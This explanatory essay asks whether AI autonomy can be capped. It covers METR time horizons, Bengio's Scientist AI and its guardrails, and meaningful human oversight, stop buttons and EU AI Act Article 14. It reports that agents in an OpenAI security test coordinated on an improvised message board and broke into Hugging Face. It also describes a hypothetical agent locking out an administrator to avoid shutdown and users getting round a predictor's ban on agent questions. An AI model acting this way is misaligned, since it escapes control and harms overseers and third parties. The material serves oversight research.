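Here *h* is the model's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1 and *h* is four hours, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can run by itself. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The people whose times METR uses know the field but not the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced colleagues.

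GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was among the five lowest models on Epoch AI's second component. A low score there means that a model's agentic results are weak relative to its general capability, not that it is a poor agent. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so it could still complete about half of the two-hour software tasks it tried.

Newer models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In a January revision, METR (2026) had estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year.

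The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. People had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so METR estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

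Doubling the length of task an AI can complete also requires a bigger improvement at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

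METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported on an evaluation that added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

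These failures support the first premise less than they may appear to, because the premise requires a system that gives excellent advice but could not act on it. A system that designs useless evaluations will do so in a chat window as well as in a scaffold. It lacks some general ability, which also limits its latent autonomy.

Reliability on ordinary work is a closer measure of the ability to act alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's own researchers use agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

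Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such in-house data with forecasts from METR's chart. Extrapolating from general capability scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. Agents can therefore finish nearly half of the tasks that last an afternoon and still fail at one in five that last 12 minutes. Some of the gap could come from in-house tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses.

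Models also fall short on other tests of long or realistic work. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a benchmark in which models can program by themselves for weeks at a time to rebuild real software from scratch. The best score by July was 56 percent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although two of them led its index of general capability.

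A model that gets most steps right but fails at the whole task can still be very useful to a person who connects the steps herself. In that sense, general ability is still ahead of latent autonomy. But developers are trying hard to close this gap, and a cap that relied on it would weaken with each release.

### How much the scaffold adds

If a model's ability to act came mainly from its scaffold, the software around it, a regulator could control that software and leave the model alone. In 2023, some researchers expected that a loop prompting the model to plan, criticise its plan and continue would supply most of the agency, and that the model itself would stay much like a tool.

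METR's experience suggests otherwise. Before testing each model, METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks. A participant in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* said that METR had compared its own scaffolds with OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding products, Codex and Claude Code, and found no significant difference. Another participant reported a general view that GPT models do better in Codex. A forum comment is weak evidence, and the comparison covered only good scaffolds. A model with no scaffold cannot run a program and would fail most of the tasks. Still, if one competent scaffold does about as well as another, most of the skill must be in the model.

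In its January revision, METR re-estimated the horizons of unchanged models using new tasks and new testing software. The estimates fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5. METR changed the tasks and the software together, so the results don't isolate the software's effect. But the largest shift was a factor of about 2.3, while a year's progress in the models lengthens horizons by a factor of roughly seven. The developer's training therefore probably affects latent autonomy more than the customer's choice of scaffold.

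The effect of a little extra training is harder to estimate. A direct test would briefly train a copy of a general model on long tasks, then compare the copy with the original in the same scaffold. Barak's figure of one thousandth is a weak substitute because it concerns a chatbot and measures the resources used for the adapter, not the competence it added. A regulator applying Aguirre's phrase "can easily be made to" would need this test above all, for every model, because it would show how much the product on sale differs from the agent someone could make from it.

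### General systems that could not act alone

GPT-4 had high generality and low latent autonomy, but only because it was bad at long tasks. Its developers had not found a way to separate the two properties, and later models became both more knowledgeable and better at working alone.

The proposal requires generality and intelligence to keep rising while latent autonomy stays near the level of GPT-4, and no leading model has shown this pattern. The leading developers were all trying to raise autonomy too, which weakens this record as evidence against the proposal. In Epoch AI's contingent world, a developer could leave out the training on long tasks and keep much of the model's other ability. Such a model might explain a disease, criticise an experiment or check a contract as well as any other. It would probably be worse at long proofs and large programs, where a system has to notice its own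 mistakes and start again. In a deep world, leaving out that training would not keep autonomy low, because models would gain the ability to act as they gained the ability to explain.

Some researchers want to design systems that have general ability without the ability to act alone, such as the proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and have no goals in it. Nobody has yet done this with a model that rivals the leading ones. For the general models that companies sell in 2026, the first premise is false if it refers to latent autonomy. A cap can restrict those models' access and require human approval, but it has to restrain an ability to act that they already have.

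## Designs for general AI without goals of its own

The leading models learned largely by imitating human text and by earning rewards for results, and either method can teach a model to pursue goals. A developer who wants generality without agency may therefore have to change how a model learns rather than restrict it afterwards. The most developed plan for this is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

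Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may have intelligence and goals but has no affordances. Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. As a precaution, they restrict two. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals and could only output probabilities, but its intelligence could keep growing.

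### From theories to probabilities

The design has two components. A world model proposes theories, meaning causal explanations of the data it has seen, and gives each a weight. A theory gets more weight if it fits the data well and if it is short. Each extra bit needed to write it down halves its starting weight. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

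Suppose two theories of how a drug works fit the trial results equally well, but one takes three more bits to write down. The longer theory gets an eighth of the shorter one's weight, so the weights are 1/9 and 8/9. If the shorter theory implies a 1 percent chance of liver damage and the longer one 90 percent, the system averages them by weight and answers about 11 percent. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 1 percent and understate the risk.

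Nobody can list every possible theory, so the group would train a neural network to approximate the average. When the group proposed this, researchers had used such methods only for short theories in particular domains.

Given the data and the starting weights, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose an answer for its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, because more computing power should bring a real system closer to that ideal. But every real system will make errors, and an unwanted aim could go unnoticed among them.

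### Learning from people without copying them

People write to persuade, sell and deceive, and a model that learns to continue their text may learn to do the same. Critics could raise this concern about any model that predicts people. To forecast what a con artist will do next, the model has to work out a good con, and it might then use that skill itself.

Bengio's group would address this by rewriting the training data, which they call contextualization. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy. It is false that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The rewritten data would contain only the true statement, with its source. Measurements, program outputs and proofs would be included as plain facts, and nearly everything else as a record of who said what. The system must then estimate whether each claim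 is true. If the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people who write such pages but nothing new about the Earth.

Users would ask their questions in the form reserved for facts. The system would treat a con artist's words as evidence about the con artist, and training would never reward it for producing more talk like that.

This reply depends on the factual form working in fields such as politics or business, where the data contain few plain facts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that it will, because one fact about the world can explain thousands of claims more compactly than thousands of separate explanations can. They treat this as an assumption to test by experiment. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cautions that training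 that rewards true answers may still produce a system that is dishonest in situations unlike those it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem, since a network could hold beliefs that it never expresses in words.

They also argue that an accurate predictor would retain enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model, since a user could ask how likely a certain person's text is to continue with each possible next word. They offer this as evidence that the design loses no knowledge. But it also means that anyone with unrestricted access could use the predictor to imitate a person, including that person's aims.

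### A forecast that causes what it predicts

A system that only outputs probabilities can still affect events if people act on them. Suppose a widely read AI forecasts whether a bank will fail this month. If it publishes a figure below 50 percent, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 10 percent. If it publishes 50 percent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99 percent.

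Rewarding an AI system whenever its published forecasts about banks came true would teach it to predict failure, because the prediction itself would make a bank almost certain to fail. The system would learn to ruin banks, even though nobody asked it to and it only published numbers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game.

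The 2026 paper calls a predictor *disinterested* if it has no stake in the consequences of its answers. To build one, developers must make its training "consequence-invariant". They may penalise the predictor for giving the wrong probability on a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after someone uses an answer. They also may not choose between versions of the predictor by checking how each version's published forecasts turned out. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

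The predictor must still be able to answer questions about its own influence. The condition for publishing a forecast *q* is:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here *y* is the event, such as the bank's failure, and *x* is the background information. Q is the predictor's probability, and Q̃ is the answer the system publishes. "Do" means somebody sets the published answer to *q*. So the published figure must equal the probability the predictor would give after taking the figure's publication into account.

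In the bank example, 10 percent and 99 percent both meet this condition. A forecast of 30 percent does not, because publishing it would make the true chance 10 percent. Sometimes no figure meets the condition. If drivers avoid a road when a jam is forecast and crowd onto it when clear traffic is forecast, every forecast may turn out wrong. The system could then publish the figure closest to the true chance that would result from publishing it.

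The predictor only estimates what would follow from each forecast, 10 percent or 99 percent, and separate software chooses between them by a rule that people have written. Bengio and colleagues would allow a rule that prefers the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as preferring the forecast that is least definite about the future. Either rule could determine whether the bank survives, but people could at least read and debate it. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

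The paper also gives consequence-invariance a stricter mathematical form. If two possible futures were equally likely given everything known beforehand, swapping them throughout a question must not change the answer. For example, suppose a counter starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, with each published forecast shifting the odds of the next step. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the counter to +5 from both sides, because its answers on the left of zero must mirror those on the right. It could still steer the counter back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out many kinds of steering but not all, and Bengio and colleagues say it is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

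### What the safety argument proves

Scientist AI would also check each answer before releasing it, using a "guardrail" that relies on the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a harm its designers have specified, compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. It then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would lead to one of the specified harms, so the system returns "no prediction". The check assumes that giving no answer is the safe option, which is not true in every setting.

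The guardrail is only as honest as the predictor behind it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it underestimates harm so consistently that, even with the guardrail on, using it raises the overall risk above a chosen limit. Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised networks are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share within any group. If R were one in a trillion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

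The proof is short, and the hard question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm needs many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each, or 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1 percent of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

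They say that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so tiny because it treats errors as independent, which is doubtful for a neural network, since it applies what it has learned across many cases. One misunderstanding about which users are vulnerable could cause all 10,000 errors at once. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1 percent than to zero. In an appendix, the paper similarly says that dangerous predictors could be much more common if training hardly penalises the errors that matter.

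The argument that C is small is stronger. Training contains no signal that rewards causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. However, nobody can yet calculate either number. Experiments could show that R is too large, but Bengio and colleagues say experiments alone could not certify that it is small.

| What the argument assumes | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|
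| Dangerous predictors are rare among networks with similar errors | One misconception causes thousands of matching errors |
| Training does not make them much more common | Something that training rewards happens to go with dangerous errors |
| The data and the starting weights of theories are neutral | Somebody selects data that lead an honest predictor to harmful answers |
| An ideal predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough | The data omit a hazard, or many small risks add up to a large one |

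The theorem gives a conditional argument against one danger, that the predictor itself will acquire a hidden aim. It does not cover misuse of an honest predictor, isolated honest mistakes, or interactions among several predictors.

### Where the agency goes

Most useful work requires action, which Bengio and colleagues would assign to the scaffold. This software calls the predictor, runs searches, uses tools and decides what to release. Its choices must all follow explicit criteria that people have audited. It may also ask an ordinary AI agent for proposals and use the predictor to screen them. If the agent proposes paying a supplier, for example, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and the scaffold makes or blocks the payment based on that estimate.

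Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not. An auditor can read the scaffold's aims if they are written in ordinary code. But if the proposals come from an agent trained in the usual way, the auditor can read only the rules for screening them, not the agent's own aims. The paper leaves the safety of such combinations to later work and places full agentic capability outside its scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

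Users could also build an agent that nobody has audited. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues themselves described a user who repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer and tells the system what happened. The same kind of loop turns a chat model into an agent.

Fornasiere and colleagues would safeguard a public version by accepting only factual questions and refusing questions about what an agent would do. Another copy of the system would filter out dangerous requests. But a user can get around the ban on questions about agents by collecting possible actions from any language model, asking how likely each is to achieve her goal, and carrying out the best one.

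A loop like this could be dangerous even if the user meant no harm. Suppose her goal is to keep a company's servers running. The most effective action might be to lock out the administrator who could switch them off. The loop would select that action because it scores highest, even though the predictor itself has no goal of keeping the servers on. Bengio and colleagues give the same reason for fearing ordinary agents: almost any goal makes it useful to avoid being stopped.

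The predictor's truthful answers would help here, because people could ask it whether an action would weaken human oversight. A guardrail that listed loss of oversight as a harm would check for this automatically. But anyone with their own copy of the predictor could remove the guardrail, and Bengio and colleagues say that controlling this risk will also take laws and international treaties.

If it worked, Scientist AI would separate generality from goals of its own, but not from latent autonomy. An expert-level version might still count as strongly autonomous under Aguirre's test, because the loop that would turn it into an agent takes little code. No one knows how well such an agent would perform. The benefit is that a person who removed the loop would be left with a predictor with no goals that would lead it to resist.

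### Whether such a system could keep up

The 2026 paper also considers the objection that such systems would lose to agents, which can run experiments, look things up and adapt as they go. It replies that the scaffold can do much of this. It may use a tool if the result makes the current answer more accurate, and the predictor can use records of past tool use to learn what a tool is likely to return. In 2025, the group also argued that a system could use its probabilities to design experiments. But it would have no drive to carry them out. If two theories fit the data equally well, it would keep averaging them until a person or the scaffold obtained new evidence.

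This reply shows that a system built around the predictor could act, but not that it would be as good or as cheap as its rivals. Developers could not train the predictor on tasks by rewarding it for real-world results, because that would give it a stake in outcomes. Some of the reinforcement learning behind recent gains in coding and mathematics might still be allowed, since a proof checker can score an answer without the answer having any effect on the world, but training an agent to get things done would not be.

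A Scientist AI that fell behind the leading agents would also be a weaker guardrail. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the AI may find ways around it. By that standard, a Scientist AI two years behind the leading agents could not safely supervise them, though it might still be a valuable research tool.

### What LawZero has built and tested

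LawZero has money and a detailed plan, but it has not published a test of a working Scientist AI. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic essay from November 2026. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that the governments of Canada and Germany had provided 300 million Canadian dollars by September 2026. Be Giant says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

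The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page described one experiment, on existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances in training, so the result suggests that a model might be able to detect when it is being trained. That is a reason to worry about current models, but it does not show whether Scientist AI would work.

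Bengio and colleagues propose several tests. Researchers could ask a predictor about a claim both as a fact and as something a person said, and check whether it distinguishes the two. They could also train many predictors from different random starting points and look for dangerous ones among those with similar errors.

LawZero's first product, a guardrail, could block harmful actions very well without showing whether a general system can be built without goals. The 2026 safety argument assumes a predictor trained from scratch on contextualized data. Under the 2025 plan, however, LawZero would make the early guardrail by further training an existing frontier model, which has already learned from ordinary human text.

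## What it takes for a person to be in control

The leading models of 2026 can already act alone, so a cap on their autonomy has to work through the people who supervise them. The second premise is that those people still determine what happens. Aguirre wants people to be deeply and centrally involved, but a person can be involved without being in control. An accountant who approves every payment without reading it is involved in all of them, but the firm would make the same payments if approval were automatic.

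### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had worked out what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

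The first condition, *tracking*, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have acted differently. Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's supplier correctly every month, but would keep paying if the supplier turned out to be a fraud. The firm would want the payments to stop in that case, so the agent does not track the firm's reason for stopping them, even though every payment so far was correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test photographs, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record is weak evidence of control because it covers only the situations that have already come up.

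The relevant reasons need not be those of the person at the controls. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry. The reasons also don't have to be good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, which is why she is to blame.

The second condition, *tracing*, is that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case that fails this condition because no one understands both. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

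Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. A commander could keep control by deciding in advance where to use a weapon, if she understands how it will behave there. Engineers can also simplify a system's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes so that the cars never meet a cyclist. Both methods suit narrow systems. A general agent may face almost any situation, so it has more reasons to track, and its abilities are harder for any one person to understand.

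The account also allows a designer or a legislator to be in control while the supervisor contributes nothing. The second premise is stronger, because it relies on the supervisor.

### High automation with high control

On older scales of automation, people lose control as machines do more. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978. It runs from a computer that offers no help (level 1) to one that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10). In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) instead puts automation and human control on separate axes, and argues that designers can often have a lot of both.

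A phone camera sets the aperture and focus and corrects for shaking hands. The user still sees the picture before she takes it, and if the camera focuses on a bush in front of her friend, she can tap her friend on the screen to change the focus.

His medical example is a pump for pain relief, which could follow any of four designs:

| | Low human control | High human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Low automation** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lock prevents doses less than 6 to 10 minutes apart |
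| **High automation** | Software chooses each dose from sensor readings, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels | The patient squeezes the trigger, software adjusts the dose and prevents an overdose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps |

Shneiderman does not want both high automation and high human control in every case. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide to inflate it, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. Excessive automation was a problem in Boeing's 737 MAX, which had flight software that the manual did not mention, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override. To guard against too much human control, a lock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the plane is on the ground.

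These examples show that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. They are weaker evidence about general AI, because the camera's user can recognise a bad picture at once and delete it. The owner of an AI agent might not discover a wrong payment for weeks, and might never know whether a legal strategy it drafted was good. Shneiderman admits that people lose skills and find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have to act, and says that researchers still need objective measures of both control and autonomy.

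If he is right, capping autonomy does not guarantee control, because an agent may wait for consent from a supervisor who cannot judge what she is consenting to.

### Approving each action or being able to intervene

Under an approval rule, the system acts only after a person says yes. Under an intervention rule, it acts unless a person stops it. If that person is asleep, an approval rule causes a delay, while an intervention rule lets every action through. Approval therefore looks safer, but it takes much more of the person's time.

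As an illustration, suppose a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check an action properly, and 1 percent of the actions are harmful.

| | 200 actions a day | 2,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review them all | 100 minutes | Almost 17 hours |
| Harmful actions | 2 | 20 |
| Harmful actions that pass if she detects 80 percent | 0.4 | 4 |
| Harmful actions that pass if she detects 20 percent | 1.6 | 16 |

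A reviewer can check the smaller number of actions before lunch, but no one person can properly review the larger number in a day. If she still has only 100 minutes, she gets three seconds for each action. If her detection rate then falls to 20 percent, 16 harmful actions pass every day instead of 0.4, even though the human share of decisions is still officially 100 percent.

She could instead read a random 200 of the 2,000 actions with full care. On average, two of those would be harmful and she would catch 1.6 of them, so more than 18 of the 20 harmful actions would pass. If software sorted the actions by risk and placed all 20 harmful ones among the 200 she reads, she would catch 16, but her control would then depend on that software.

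Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that neither approving single actions nor reviewing patterns afterwards is enough to oversee agents. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose the time she hoped to save if she approved each reply, but if she only reviews monthly statistics, she may learn of a breach of confidence after the harm is done.

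Baum and colleagues propose that the user write down in advance the agent's rules and values, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. The agent works within these terms, and she later reads its logs and reasons and revises the terms. This is meant to make the agent track what they call distal reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, as well as proximal ones, such as sending a particular reply now. An agent that tracked only proximal reasons could answer every message politely and still, over several weeks, tell a journalist most of an unpublished result.

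Managers delegate to employees this way, but employees also pick up unwritten expectations from colleagues, and managers can talk to them to check that they have understood. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that neither is dependable with an AI agent. The owner may write the wrong terms, the agent may misread or break them, and she may miss the problem in the logs. If the agent decides when to hand a matter back, she will hear only about the problems it recognises. The proposal saves her time but requires her to trust the agent more than if she approved each action.

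### A stop button and no way to tell when to press it

Suppose the accountant no longer approves payments but only watches them scroll past, with a working stop button and full authority to use it. The fraudulent payments look like all the others, so she can't tell which ones to stop. The button makes no difference if she never presses it, and if she presses it whenever she feels uneasy, she mostly stops honest payments.

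*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an overseer to be able to reduce risk, and she meets only three of them.

| Condition | What it means | The accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Some action of hers would prevent the harm | Yes, the button works |
| Epistemic access | She knows that harm is likely and what would prevent it | No |
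| Self-control | She can choose that action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Yes, unless boredom wears her down |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Yes |

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. By that standard, the accountant is not responsible for a fraud she had no way to recognise, even if her contract names her as responsible. People in her position may also feel that they are not responsible. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable about the situation than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash.

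An alarm can provide some of the missing knowledge, but someone still has to interpret it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a security test. Staff traced the activity to an improvised message board the agents were using and decided the test did not need to stop. The following month, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI learned that its own test was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI had the power to stop the test in June, although the warning is easier to recognise in hindsight.

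Knowledge is not always enough either. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez concludes that a stop requires a device, someone with the authority to use it, and agreement on what evidence is sufficient and whose judgement counts.

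He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. A database of harms leaves out many systems that somebody stopped in time, so this figure doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail. The reasons nobody stopped the systems are more informative. With deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, someone could usually have intervened but lacked clear legal authority. With vehicles, robots and agents, there was mostly no technical way to stop them.

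Stopping can also do damage. Perez notes that an abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators must shut it down in a set order. An agent halted halfway through moving a company's accounts could leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. An overseer therefore has to know both when and how to stop a system.

### What Article 14 requires

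The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI, a category that covers certain sensitive uses and some AI in regulated products. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system's provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without adequate checking
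- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Most of this list matches the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues. The list covers knowledge as well as power, so a stop button alone would not satisfy it. They find little in the list about the overseer's intentions, and they criticise the Act for requiring "effective" oversight without usably defining "effective".

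Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people be able to intervene in an AI system's operation. It requires human approval only when a system identifies someone by their face or other bodily features. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The article comes close to meeting the first half of tracing, since it requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but it does not ensure that the person who understands the system is also accountable for it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. This division could reproduce the gap between the programmers and the commanders.

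None of these duties was yet in force in early December 2026. The EU amended the Act that year and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the Commission's text, current to 27 July, shows no change to Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses named in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most of the technical standards for how companies should comply were still unfinished. An agent that pays suppliers or writes software might not count as high-risk.

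### When the machine is right more often than its overseer

An overseer with the time, the authority and a fair understanding of the system may still make its results worse. Suppose an AI system and a person each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The AI is right 95 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, and their errors are independent.

Of the 1,000 questions, the AI and the person are both right on 760 and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 190, and only the person is right on 40. They therefore disagree 230 times, and the AI is right in about 83 percent of those cases. If the person overrules the AI every time they disagree, the final answers are her own, and accuracy falls from the 95 percent the AI would reach alone to 80 percent.

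A veto may still be worth keeping, because the person can choose when to use it. Overruling the AI raises accuracy as long as she is right more than half the time when she does it. If she corrects 30 of its 40 errors and wrongly overrules it 10 times, accuracy rises to 97 percent.

She could also respond to a disagreement by pausing the decision instead of reversing it. If a second, slower check always found the right answer, checking all 230 disagreements would correct 40 errors and raise accuracy to 99 percent. That is nearly six checks for each error corrected, which is too many for spelling mistakes but worthwhile for payments that nobody can recover.

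The AI's 95 percent figure is also an average over familiar conditions. A new kind of fraud could get past it repeatedly, and a person who noticed could stop the payments while engineers looked for the cause. A person may also have reasons to refuse a payment that are missing from the system's data. For example, the firm's owner may decide not to pay a company that uses forced labour, even if the system correctly predicts that the company's invoice is valid.

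All of these benefits depend on the person noticing something the AI missed. If she were wrong whenever the AI was, the AI would be right in every disagreement and her veto could only do harm. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's answer first tend to look for information that fits it, which makes shared errors more likely. She could write down her own answer before seeing the AI's, but then she would have to do all the work herself.

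## Experiments on intermediate levels of automation

Since the 1970s, psychologists and engineers have tested how well people supervise machines, mostly in simulated control rooms, cockpits and vehicles. Many of these experiments study intermediate automation, in which the machine does much of the work while a person supervises, approves or takes over. A cap on autonomy would put most users of general AI in that person's position.

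### Levels and stages

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their ten-level scale for people who operate undersea vehicles remotely. At levels 2 to 4, the computer lists the options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5, it carries out its recommendation if the operator approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless she vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9, it acts first and then always tells her, tells her if she asks, or tells her only if it decides to. A rule that an AI agent must get approval before acting corresponds to level 5, and a rule that lets a person intervene before a deadline corresponds to level 6.

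The scale describes one decision, but most jobs also involve finding things out and acting on what is decided. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In a hospital, an alarm that picks out an abnormal reading automates the first stage, and software that makes a diagnosis automates the second. Software that recommends a treatment automates the third, and a pump that delivers the drug automates the fourth. A hospital could automate diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

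Researchers say a system's *degree of automation* rises when the machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. Parasuraman and his co-authors warn that automation also changes the work people still do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described how automation changes an operator's work in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considers an engineer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of an industrial plant as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the engineer could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

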